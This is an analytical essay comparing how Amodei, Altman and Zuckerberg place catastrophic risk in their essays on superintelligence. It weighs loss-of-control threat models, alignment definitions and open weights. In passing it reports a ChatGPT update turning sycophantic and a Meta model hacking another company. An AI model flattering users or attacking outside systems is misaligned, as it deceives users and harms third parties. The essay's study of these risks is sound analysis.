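# How Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg place catastrophic risk in their essays on superintelligence

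## The essays and how to compare what they say about risk

Since July 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have published essays on what very powerful artificial intelligence will bring. Each runs a company that is trying to build it. All three expect machines to outdo people at most intellectual work soon. They differ in how they treat the dangers. Amodei has written an essay of about 20,000 words on them, while a short essay by Zuckerberg on the same technology has two sentences about them.

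The three firms earn their money differently. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, largely to businesses. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing a stock market listing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells subscriptions and charges companies and software developers to use its models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, mostly on Facebook and Instagram, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Meta can therefore give a model away without giving away its main product, which is harder for Anthropic and OpenAI.

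### The essays in order

- July 2024: in an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg made the case for releasing AI models freely. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) set this against the closed approach of OpenAI and Google.
- 23 September 2024: on his personal blog Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, forecast an era of shared prosperity. News coverage, such as Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, seized on the date he suggested.
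- October 2024, about 14,500 words: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, set out to sketch the world with powerful AI "if everything goes right".
- 10 June 2025, about 1,700 words: Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, announced no particular purpose. He described how the arrival of superintelligence would feel to people living through it.
- 30 July 2025, 616 words: Zuckerberg used Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* to state the company's vision of a superintelligence for each person.
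- 26 January 2026, about 20,000 words by the count of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*: Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, undertook to map the risks and begin a "battle plan" against them.
- 25–26 April 2026: Altman wrote OpenAI's *Our principles*, a statement of five commitments. Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, lists them as democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.
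- 8 June 2026: Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, presented a plan for spreading the gains from AI widely. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.
- 28 July 2026: Zuckerberg previewed a new framework in the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).
- 10 August 2026, 6,542 words: in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg gave that framework in full and called it a "philosophy" for using superintelligence well.
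- September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities.
- November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation built on five principles.

One can also add Amodei's discussion, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, of how slowly political institutions move compared with the technology. Amodei wrote the only essays on the list whose stated subject is danger or the response to it.

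### The terms

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Altman and Zuckerberg use the word without defining it precisely. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition nearly word for word in 2026, when he turned from benefits to risks. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is a very capable agent that each person directs towards their own goals. The capabilities may be much the same, but people would worry about whether a country is hostile and about whom an assistant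 serves.

Alignment, in the broadest sense, is getting an AI system to pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. The three leaders do not agree on whose goals those are:

- For Altman they are what people "collectively really want over the long-term". He gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit short-term impulses against a person's longer-term preferences.
- In the August 2026 essay from Meta, Zuckerberg defines alignment as an agent's sharing the goals and values of its individual user, within legal and safety boundaries, in place of those of the company that built it.
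- Amodei offers no one-line definition in his January 2026 essay. What Amodei fears there is a model that develops coherent, destructive behaviour nobody intended, so for him an aligned model is above all one that does not do this.

Zuckerberg reasons that if billions of people come to use and trust personal agents, the developers must already have solved alignment. That conclusion would not follow under Altman's definition of alignment, by which social media feeds are misaligned even though billions of people use them.

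Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, even if the AI obeys them. Amodei distinguishes misuse by a terrorist who wants destruction from misuse by a dictator or company that wants to seize power. The second kind overlaps with concentration of power, where a few companies, governments, people or AI systems hold most of the capability. "Catastrophic risk" covers any of these if it threatens mass death, lasting loss of human control, or a seizure of power on a national or world scale. Job loss, which all three leaders discuss, does not by itself reach that threshold.

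Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work of building better AI, but the leaders also define this term differently. In June 2025 Altman saw a "larval version" in researchers' use of AI tools to speed up AI research, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human help. Amodei applies the term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he sees already starting across the industry. Zuckerberg's 2026 definition is the strictest. He says a self-improving system is "by definition" advancing its own goals, and that it needs a share of computing power to do so. If two of them report that self-improvement has begun, they may be describing different things.

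The last term is open weights. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. If a firm publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the firm cannot take it back. Keeping the weights on its own servers lets the firm refuse requests or cut off a customer. The essays usually say "open source", which strictly means releasing more than the weights, such as the code needed to rebuild the model.

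### Six questions

"Risk placement" is the name used here for how an essay treats danger. Six questions describe it:

1. Where in the text does the first danger appear?
2. What share of the text deals with danger?
3. Which dangers does the writer name?
4. What causes them: AI itself, people who misuse it, concentrated power, or the loss of jobs?
5. Does the good future depend on solving them?
6. Who is to act?

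Position is the easiest of these to establish and probably the least reliable, because a reader going by the opening lines alone would mix up the subjects of two of Amodei's essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* is about benefits, yet it opens with a sentence about how much Amodei thinks and talks about risks. He spends the first paragraph of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for slowing AI down, on cured diseases and economic growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that he feels obliged to begin with AI's potential, which he asserts more than he argues for.

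The share of an essay that deals with risk depends on what counts as risk. The concerns Zuckerberg listed as risks in August 2026 included biological weapons and human control of superintelligence, but also whether towns near data centres benefit and whether the United States stays ahead. Well over half of the Meta essay deals with risk if everything on that list counts, but much less does if only catastrophic risk counts. The narrower count, with job loss noted separately, is better for comparing the three men, because the broader one gives a long passage on school funding in Louisiana as much weight as one on bioterrorism.

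In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of geniuses appeared. He gives five answers: the AI's own intentions, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of very rapid change. This list is useful for comparing the essays because most of what Altman and Zuckerberg discuss fits in it. The causes need comparing too, since two writers can name the same danger and trace it to different sources. Amodei traces a loss of control largely to how developers train a model and how well they can see inside it, while Zuckerberg traces it to a single dominant system with no rivals to check it.

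That disagreement also appears in how far each writer's plan depends on safety, which is more informative than a count of the words about risk. A writer may treat safety as a condition that must be met before the good future can follow. Altman does so when he puts solving alignment first and making superintelligence cheap and widely available second. Zuckerberg in 2026 comes close to the reverse, because he expects wide distribution itself to produce safety. A writer may also mention a danger that has no effect on the rest of the argument. One test for this is to check whether the plan still makes sense without the passage on danger.

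Who should act depends largely on the cause of the risk. If the problem is careless training, developers must take more care, and governments may have to make them. If the problem is concentration of power, much of the remedy lies with ordinary users and their agents, and rules that restrict access could make things worse.

### Threat and efficacy

How alarming an essay sounds depends on both the threat it describes and the efficacy of the response it recommends, which are easily confused. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model to explain why frightening health messages sometimes change people's behaviour and sometimes make them stop listening. In the model, people first weigh the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. If the threat seems slight, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they weigh efficacy, meaning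 whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it. They act against the danger if efficacy also seems high, but if it seems low, they manage their fear instead, through denial, avoidance or turning against whoever sent the warning.

The January 2026 essay scores high on both threat and efficacy. Amodei imagines an official reporting the gravest national security threat in a century, "possibly ever", but also writes that the odds of coming through are good if people act. In November he made the point about efficacy directly, arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

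The threat and efficacy scores can also differ, because a writer can describe a danger without offering a remedy, or be confident of coping with a danger he has barely described. *The Gentle Singularity* leans toward the second. Altman writes that "we do need to solve the safety issues" but says little about what failure would look like, and he has great faith in society's ability to adapt. Amodei attacks the combination of high threat and low efficacy as "doomerism"; he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. None of the three takes that position, which would be strange for the head of a company building the technology.

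Witte's model needs some adjustment here. It grew out of health advice that readers could follow themselves, such as giving up smoking, but hardly anyone who reads these essays can align an AI model. Efficacy here therefore means that the writer offers a remedy that some named party, usually a company or a government, could carry out. Witte's model also describes how an audience reacts, and the text alone cannot show whether readers came away frightened or reassured.

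### What a comparison of texts cannot settle

The longest of these essays is more than thirty times the length of the shortest. The two sentences on safety in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* make up 26 of its 616 words, or about 4 percent. The same share of *The Adolescence of Technology* would be over 800 words, longer than Zuckerberg's entire essay. Any fair comparison has to give both percentages and word counts, because percentages don't show this difference and word counts favour longer essays.

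An essay's purpose also affects how much of it is about risk. Amodei said in 2024 that he was writing about the upside, and explained why he would probably keep talking mostly about risks elsewhere, so the small share of that essay given to danger is weak evidence of low concern. But leaders choose what their essays are for. If over two years one leader writes about benefits and then about risks, while another writes about benefits each time, that pattern is better evidence of their concern than the share in any one essay. Word counts have a similar problem. PPC Land found that Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay used "balance of power" 23 times and never used "advertising", which shows what he wanted to stress but not how dangerous he thinks AI is.

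The essays also show what each leader chose to say, which may not be what he believes. Each man has a commercial interest in the argument he makes. Karpf, a regular critic of manifestos by technology executives, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. The Star reported that doubters of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter thought Meta had come late to AI and hoped free models would open up a field that others led. Amodei has acknowledged the problem, explaining that he said little about benefits partly because AI companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists. A commercial motive does not make an argument false or insincere, and Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

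Events also affect the texts. Harvey noted that Altman's principles followed a month of news stories that bore on whether OpenAI would keep to them. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's long essay came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. A change of emphasis from one essay to the next may reflect a change of mind, or only a response to recent bad press.

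## July to October 2024: where the three leaders started

Zuckerberg published his open letter on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model up to then. Altman posted his essay in September, while OpenAI was closing a funding round of around $6 billion. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) counted the round as an incentive to talk up what AI might be worth. Amodei's essay followed in October, within days of a revision to Anthropic's safety rules. Each writer names at least one large danger and recommends more AI as part of the answer: freely published models for Zuckerberg, more chips and electricity for Altman, and a fast build-up by a group of democracies for Amodei.

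The six questions give these answers for the three texts. The word counts for Zuckerberg and Altman are approximate.

| | Zuckerberg, July | Altman, September | Amodei, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first danger appears | In the last of three main parts, after the benefits to developers and to Meta | Past the middle | In the first sentence |
| Share of the text | About a quarter on safety, mostly misuse and China | 27 words on war and inequality out of some 1,100; about 200 more on jobs | About 700 words out of 14,500 on authoritarian power and how to defeat it |
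| Dangers named | Misuse, concentration of power, a lead for China; runaway AI in passing | War over AI, AI for the rich, disrupted jobs | Autocracy, war, unequal access, an economy that no longer needs people |
| Cause | Bad actors, and models kept closed | Too little computing power | Human conflict, in which AI can help either side |
| Does the good future depend on solving them? | Yes, and openness is most of the solution | On ending the shortage, yes; otherwise he expects success | Yes, as he states at the start |
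| Who should act | Developers and governments that back open models | Whoever can build or permit infrastructure | Democratic governments and AI companies together |

### Zuckerberg's safety case for open release

Zuckerberg begins with the history of Unix. Big technology companies sold their own closed versions of this operating system until Linux, a free one, overtook them. He expects AI to go the same way. Developers would gain models they can adapt and run themselves, and Meta would escape dependence on a competitor. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* identifies that competitor as Apple, whose control over what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone he gives as a major reason for promoting open source AI.

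Safety comes in only when he turns to the benefits for the world. His argument has six steps:

1. AI can do harm unintentionally or intentionally. Unintentional harm comes from a system whose operators meant well, for instance a chatbot that gives bad health advice. Intentional harm comes from a bad actor who uses a model to hurt people.
2. Unintentional harm covers most of what people worry about. Zuckerberg includes here the extreme scenarios, in which an AI copies itself or pursues some goal to humanity's ruin, and he calls most of the truly catastrophic ones science fiction.
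3. Open models should be safer against unintentional harm, because anyone can examine and test them. Open source software has been more secure for the same reason.
4. With intentional harm, the thing to measure is how much a model adds to what an attacker could quickly find with a search engine, since models learn from material that is already on the internet.
5. Individuals may one day use AI to devise entirely new harms. If AI is widespread by then, and everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can hold small bad actors in check because they have more computing power.
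6. Keeping models closed would not stop a state such as China. Its spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, and the best AI would then belong to a few large companies and America's adversaries.

Zuckerberg raises loss of control in the second step of this argument and drops it in the third. He does not call the danger impossible, but he groups it with bad health advice, offers the same remedy for both, and spends the rest of the safety passage on misuse and China. His remedy therefore depends on the comparison with open source software, which is weaker than it looks. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code and then send out a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Outside researchers can learn more from a model they can take apart than from one they can only query, which is a real advantage of open release. But if they discover that the model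 behaves dangerously, the copies people have already downloaded stay as they are.

The fifth step matters most for the later history of Meta's position, and it depends on several assumptions about attackers and defenders. Zuckerberg cites Meta's experience using large AI systems to catch spammers and other abusers who use smaller ones. But Meta controls Facebook, so it can see every post and its moderators can delete what slips through. Any single attack there also does little damage. Someone who releases a pathogen in a city needs to succeed only once, and the release cannot be undone.

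More computing power also has to produce better defence about as fast as the attack happens. That is plausible for software, where a defender can run the same model over its own code and fix the flaws before an intruder finds them. It is much less plausible for biology, because experiments on cells, animals and people take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. Amodei made this point in October, in a hopeful context, and cited the COVID vaccines as an unusually fast case; they took nine months to win approval. A government with a thousand times the attacker's computing power would still have to make and distribute a vaccine.

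Zuckerberg's case also depends on the large actors being the good ones. His argument against misuse works only if institutions keep more computing power than criminals, while he answers the worry about concentrated power by saying that everyone gets the model. These claims are compatible, because open weights give everyone the same model without giving them equal computing power. But a company or government with an enormous number of chips could use that advantage against ordinary people as easily as against criminals, and the only check he offers is the hope that many institutions will have AI too.

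His sixth step is stronger than critics of open release tend to admit. A safety plan that relies on secrecy fails if the secrets leak, and in 2024 few AI companies could have kept out a determined intelligence service. But theft by one state spreads a model less widely than publishing it does. The lone attacker in the fifth step has no spies, so he gets the model only if somebody publishes it.

Meta's openness also had limits, though they have little effect on this argument. *Entrepreneur* noted that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had refused to apply the term to the earlier Llama 2 because Meta restricted how people could use the model. Such licence terms constrain companies but do nothing to stop criminals. A year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote in "Personal Superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced,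 which Nolan (2025) read as a possible retreat.

### Altman and the shortage of computing power

Altman too wanted AI in as many hands as possible, but he saw hardware as the obstacle. He first mentions a danger in his post "The Intelligence Age" on the third page of a five-page printout. Without enough infrastructure, he writes, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy is to make computing power cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips.

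These are serious harms, and a war between major powers over AI would be catastrophic by any definition. But Altman attributes them to too little AI. If he is right, delaying a data centre makes the world more dangerous, and the spending that serves OpenAI's growth also prevents wars and inequality. Altman doesn't use the word safety for any of this, but he gives building infrastructure the role that other writers give safety measures.

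In *An AI Call to Arms*, a commentary written in the days after the post appeared, Siegler took this passage to be the post's real point, "buried" beneath grander promises. He noticed that the United Nations General Assembly was about to begin its annual debate and read the post as an appeal to governments, because OpenAI could raise any amount of money and still lack electricity without their help. He called the post self-serving but agreed with most of it.

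Abundant computing should widen access to AI by making it cheaper. But Fast Company Middle East thought AI was more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few people with the resources and skills to apply it. Amodei, writing about poor countries a few weeks later, gave more weight to corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments, which more chips would not fix. A shortage is one reason to go to war over AI, and the fear that a rival will get ahead is another. A larger supply of chips does not remove that fear, because each side wants more of them than the other. Altman was modest about how far prices could fall, telling Axios' Ina Fried that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was a nice aspiration and not a literal statement.

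The other harm he specifies is to jobs, which get about 200 words, seven times as many as war and inequality together. It is also the only harm he gives as an example of AI's "downsides". He expects significant changes in the labour market, both good and bad. As Fortune (2024) pointed out, he immediately softens this by saying that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think and that he has "no fear" that people will run out of things to do. He ends with the lamplighter, a job that disappeared and that nobody now wants. He reassures worried readers about employment but says almost nothing about the other harms.

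Altman's other remarks about risk are general. He mentions "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges", a phrase McKay picked out in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, and says the story will not be entirely positive. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, he writes that people must work out how to "navigate the risks in front of us" because the upside is so tremendous, but he never says which risks. He also writes that it is a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge, since "deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Deep learning is the method behind current AI, in which large networks learn from data. The remaining problems could include alignment, but he doesn't say so.

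Axios remarked that Altman did not even try to counter the fear, held by many experts, that a superintelligent AI could turn on its makers. The omission is odd given his predictions. He thinks superintelligence may arrive in "a few thousand days", and 3,000 days from the post would end in December 2032, according to the date Siegler got from ChatGPT. He also expects AI systems to become good enough to help build their successors. He presents this as a benefit, in the same sentence as faster science, but people who worry about losing control think things could begin to go wrong fastest at that point.

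One could excuse some of this because the post is short and personal. VentureBeat pointed out that Altman published it on his own website rather than the company's, which suggested a personal opinion rather than an official position. But OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, which explained the company's first television advertisement, shown during the Super Bowl, later borrowed both his title and his argument that the benefits begin with getting the tool to as many people as possible.

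### Amodei's reasons for writing about benefits

Amodei was the only one of the three to explain why he had chosen his subject. He writes that people take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about risk, but that one of his main reasons for doing so is that risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. On this view, his work on risk and his hopeful essay belong to the same project. The claim is also a strong one, because it implies that the benefits need no argument and will arrive once the danger has passed.

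Amodei gives four reasons for usually writing about the dangers of AI. The most important is that he thinks effort makes more difference there. Market forces will produce much of AI's good unless the risks derail everything, but the outcome of the risks is still unsettled, and people's actions can greatly change the odds. He also doesn't want to sound like a propagandist, and he dislikes the way some company leaders talk about the future as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he wants to avoid the flavour of science fiction because it makes readers take large claims less seriously. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had used the label "science fiction" for the extreme dangers.

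Amodei weighs one consideration against all this, which is that fear alone does not motivate people well enough. They also need something to fight for. Looking back in January 2026, he said it was odd that neither the people who wanted AI to go faster nor those who campaigned for safety had provided it.

Amodei describes the case in which everything goes right. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to take 5 to 10 years, and thinks that most mental illness could be cured or prevented in a similar time. He is less sure about social change than about science. He is hopeful but not confident about economic growth in poor countries, and he admits that his ideas about government may be "unrealistically utopian". The later parts of the essay also depend on the earlier ones, because he opens the fourth by supposing that the first three have gone well, and the fifth by supposing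 the same of the first four.

Amodei gives the least space to his largest assumption, that AI systems will do what people want. Nearly all of these benefits depend on it, but he deals with it in a parenthesis, within a list of things that limit how fast intelligence can change the world. He notes there that an aligned AI would not break laws or hurt people to get results, and that "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks." In a footnote on recursive self-improvement, he says that powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that the effect on the world will be smaller than one might imagine, because experiments and other practical limits will still slow things down. He may be right about the speed of medicine, but the footnote does not address whether people could still control the resulting systems, which his premise allows him to leave out.

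Amodei and Altman both mention the danger to jobs, but they treat it differently. Amodei agrees that people will keep useful work for a while, since someone whose AI does 90 percent of a job can concentrate on the remaining 10 percent. But he thinks that in the long run AI will do nearly everything better and more cheaply, so this will stop being true and the present economic system will no longer make sense. He doesn't know what should replace it. He expects a universal basic income to be only a small part of any answer, and warns that exploitative outcomes are possible.

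### Peace and governance, where the premise gives way

In the fourth of his five parts, about 1,800 words on peace and governance, Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI will by its nature favour democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will favour health, because both sides in a conflict can use it. He worries that autocrats may gain more from AI, because it should make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He recalls earlier hopes that failed, including that trade would make China more liberal and that the internet would weaken dictators. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that it will take sacrifice.

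Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition, a plan he calls an "entente strategy" after a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. The members would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported their effort to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. If the strategy worked, democracies might keep their advantage permanently, a state he calls an "eternal 1991".

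In his account, AI begins to help democracy only after that. Democracies in control of the best systems could counter propaganda and get uncensored information to people living under dictators. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI with superhuman skill at organising peaceful resistance. The other half of the part covers improvements within democracies, such as less biased courts and public services that people can actually use.

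The plan drew more opposition than anything else in the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the replies in *AI #86* (2024). Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risk, asked what a rival government would do if it learned that others meant to keep it permanently inferior. It might give up, but it might also threaten sanctions, cyberattacks or a blockade. T. Greer, a writer on strategy and China, doubted that people everywhere would choose liberal democracy once they heard the truth, since it cannot win free elections in many countries.

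The physicist Max Tegmark objected to the strategy on other grounds. In *The Hopium Wars* he argued that the machines would be the only winners of a race between the United States and China, because neither country knows how to control what it is racing to build. This is the most fundamental objection, because it challenges the premise of the whole essay. Scaling quickly to stay ahead of China makes sense if alignment is already solved or sure to be solved in time. Otherwise, speed leaves less time to solve it, and a strategy meant to counter autocracy makes loss of control more likely. Amodei set that danger aside at the start of the essay. This matters little in the chapters on medicine, since the danger wouldn't change how anyone designs a clinical trial. But here he is recommending a policy that governments would have to carry out while the danger is still present.

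Mowshowitz found the discussion bizarre for a related reason. Amodei assumes that people will stay in control of powerful AI, without saying how, and then asks whether democrats or dictators will hold power. The two questions are probably connected. For example, if staying in control required a single closely guarded project, that would do much to determine who governs.

### Setting a risk aside and playing it down

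A writer who sets a risk aside tells readers that the argument holds only if the risk is dealt with, and that it may not be. Playing a risk down means suggesting that it is small or that someone will take care of it. Both can take equally little space, but only the writer who sets the risk aside tells readers what happens if the assumption is false.

By that standard, Amodei sets alignment aside. He says in his first paragraph that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, makes everything that follows conditional, and writes near the end that he does not know whether the world he has described is realistic. Altman comes closer to playing risk down, because he predicts that "we will solve the remaining problems" and gives readers no reason to ask what would happen if we failed. Zuckerberg is harder to place. He argues that open release makes AI safer, which is more than Altman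 offers because readers can test and reject the claim. But by calling the extreme scenarios science fiction, he also invites readers not to take them seriously.

Mowshowitz, who liked the 14,500-word essay, complained that Amodei openly assumes aligned AI but then writes in a way that makes the assumption easy to forget, so readers may take the good outcome for the likely one. Some of the detail encourages this, because Amodei calls his claims predictions, gives dates and rates for them, and defends them against people who find them too fast or too slow. The commentator Matthew Barnett complained that it was unclear whether Amodei was forecasting the future or describing one he would like.

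Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, went further and argued that alignment could not sensibly be left out at all. He compared the essay to praising the light shows and precise cutting that nuclear explosions would allow if people could shape them. In his comparison, the hard part is shaping the explosion rather than building the bomb, and the explosion's size is a poor guide to how much good it could do. Mowshowitz thought the comparison went too far but had a point. It does go too far for the years just after the essay, when imperfectly aligned systems were already doing useful work in science and medicine. But Amodei's 2024 essay contains no reply to it for systems as capable as the ones he describes.

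None of this shows that ordinary readers forgot the condition, since the people who complained had all noticed it, and most had thought about alignment for years. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, defended the essay as a necessary answer to which future people are fighting for, though he put the chance that the control problem never gets solved at about 25 percent. He thought the essay would help the people who build AI work together, but allowed that it was not the best thing for someone writing AI laws to read.

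## June 2025: Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman used to write about the danger in much starker terms. His 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was less likely to wipe people out from malice than because they were in the way of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), published that June, reported his quip that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." By early 2023 he was running OpenAI and still described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", according to a *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, OpenAI promised to operate as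 if the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people, were existential. The company warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm", and expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments.

Much of this had gone by February 2025, when Altman posted *Three Observations*. The essay is about the economics of AI: how capability rises with spending, how prices fall about tenfold a year, and how much value each gain in intelligence brings. Altman expects some safety decisions to be unpopular, but he treats safety as something to balance against individual empowerment, and he leans towards empowerment as AGI gets closer. OpenAI's 2026 principles, by contrast, allow for periods when the company trades some empowerment for resilience. Altman contrasts empowerment with the danger that authoritarian governments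 will use AI for mass surveillance. In 2023 OpenAI had named both an autocratic regime and a misaligned superintelligence as possible causes of grievous harm. Two years later Altman mentioned only the regime, along with a worry that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

Altman returned to alignment four months later in "The Gentle Singularity", making it the first step of a plan near the end of the essay.

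### Where the dangers appear

Technologists use "singularity" for a point after which machines drive progress too fast for people to foresee what comes next. Altman opens by announcing that "the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025) explains in *Past the event horizon?* that "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and that people in the field disagree about whether it will be slow or fast. Kahn took the word "gentle" to mean that Altman expects a slow takeoff, or at least a fairly slow one.

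Altman's timetable is fast by ordinary standards. He expects systems that can work out novel insights in 2026 and says useful robots may follow in 2027. Later, he expects robots to build other robots, and intelligence and energy to be "wildly abundant" by the 2030s. He mentions danger at four points in this forecast.

| Paragraph, out of 26 | What Altman writes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A small misalignment can do great harm across hundreds of millions of users | 18 words |
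| 17 to 19 | Whole classes of jobs will go, but people will be richer and will find new things to do | About 270 words |
| 21 | Living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable" | One sentence |
| 22, with a two-item list | Safety issues, alignment, concentration of power | About 225 words |

The safety passage takes up about 13 percent of the essay, and the passage on jobs is slightly longer.

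The sentence about misalignment in paragraph 5 follows Altman's boast that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. He could have illustrated misalignment with a recent example but didn't. Six weeks earlier, Nolan (2025) had reported in Fortune that a series of updates had made ChatGPT so sycophantic that users complained. OpenAI had not intended this and was hurrying to undo it.

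That episode fits the sentence well and shows how far Altman had moved since 2015. He had feared a single system with the wrong goal, but by 2025 he was describing a slight fault multiplied by an enormous number of users. The harm could still be very large. But users notice a flattering chatbot and complain, and the company can withdraw the update. People can therefore correct this kind of misalignment after the fact, which they couldn't do with the system he described in 2015 because no one would be left alive.

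Altman concedes that jobs will be lost but then reassures readers, as he did in "The Intelligence Age". A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, he writes, would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hopes people now would think the same of jobs a thousand years ahead. He also adds a new argument, that people are built to care about other people and don't care very much about machines. If so, some work will keep its value because a human does it.

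### Alignment first, distribution second

Altman suggests that the best path "might be something like" first solving the alignment problem, so that the industry can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The industry would then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom, within broad bounds that society has to decide on.

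A robust guarantee would have to hold in situations the developers never foresaw, for systems cleverer than the people checking them. Behaving well in tests, or nearly all the time, would not be enough. Altman does not explain why alignment has to come before distribution, but paragraph 5 gives a reason, which is that wide release multiplies any faults a system has.

OpenAI does not follow this order with its current models. In January, Altman (2025) had written on the same blog that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from what happens. Under that policy, distribution comes first and helps to produce alignment. The two policies are compatible if the June order applies only to superintelligence, but then somebody has to decide where superintelligence begins. Altman's own account makes that hard, because in the paragraph just before the plan he writes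 that the singularity happens bit by bit and that progress is "one smooth curve". If so, there is no obvious point at which to stop releasing models and check that the company has the guarantee.

Altman's example of misaligned AI, the social media feed, shows newcomers that a misaligned system doesn't have to be stupid or broken. The feed's software learns which posts keep a person scrolling and shows more of them, so it can get better at its task while acting against the person's long-term preferences.

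In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two safety researchers who disagreed over whether the example misleads. Eli Lifland thought a story about short-term and long-term goals gave the wrong impression, because his main fear was that nobody would be able to align a superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish replied that long-term goals seemed the right target, since anyone who can align AI with one can align it with some goal. He still thought Altman was "wildly optimistic".

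Mowshowitz adds that feeds are already aligned with the companies that run them. He writes that everyone knows how to make a feed serve its users better and why the companies don't. This supports Lifland, because a conflict of interest between a company and its customers calls for different incentives or regulation. A reader who takes the feed as the typical case could miss the technical problem that developers cannot yet reliably give a very capable system the goals they intend.

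On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Altman admitted to "some trepidation" that everyone could be sucked into a feed of worthless videos that software had optimised to hold their attention. He set a test that follows from his June definition of alignment: most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If OpenAI could not achieve that, it would close the app. But he also promised that if people truly wanted to scroll through things that made them angry, OpenAI would help them do it, because it did not want to be paternalistic. So he would not let the software overrule a short-term preference that a user insisted on, and it is unclear how much the user's long-term preference would then affect what the feed showed.

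### If nobody solves alignment

Altman makes alignment a precondition but does not say what should happen if nobody meets it. OpenAI could wait, release something weaker, or go ahead because a competitor was about to. He also doesn't say who would judge whether the precondition has been met, or on what evidence.

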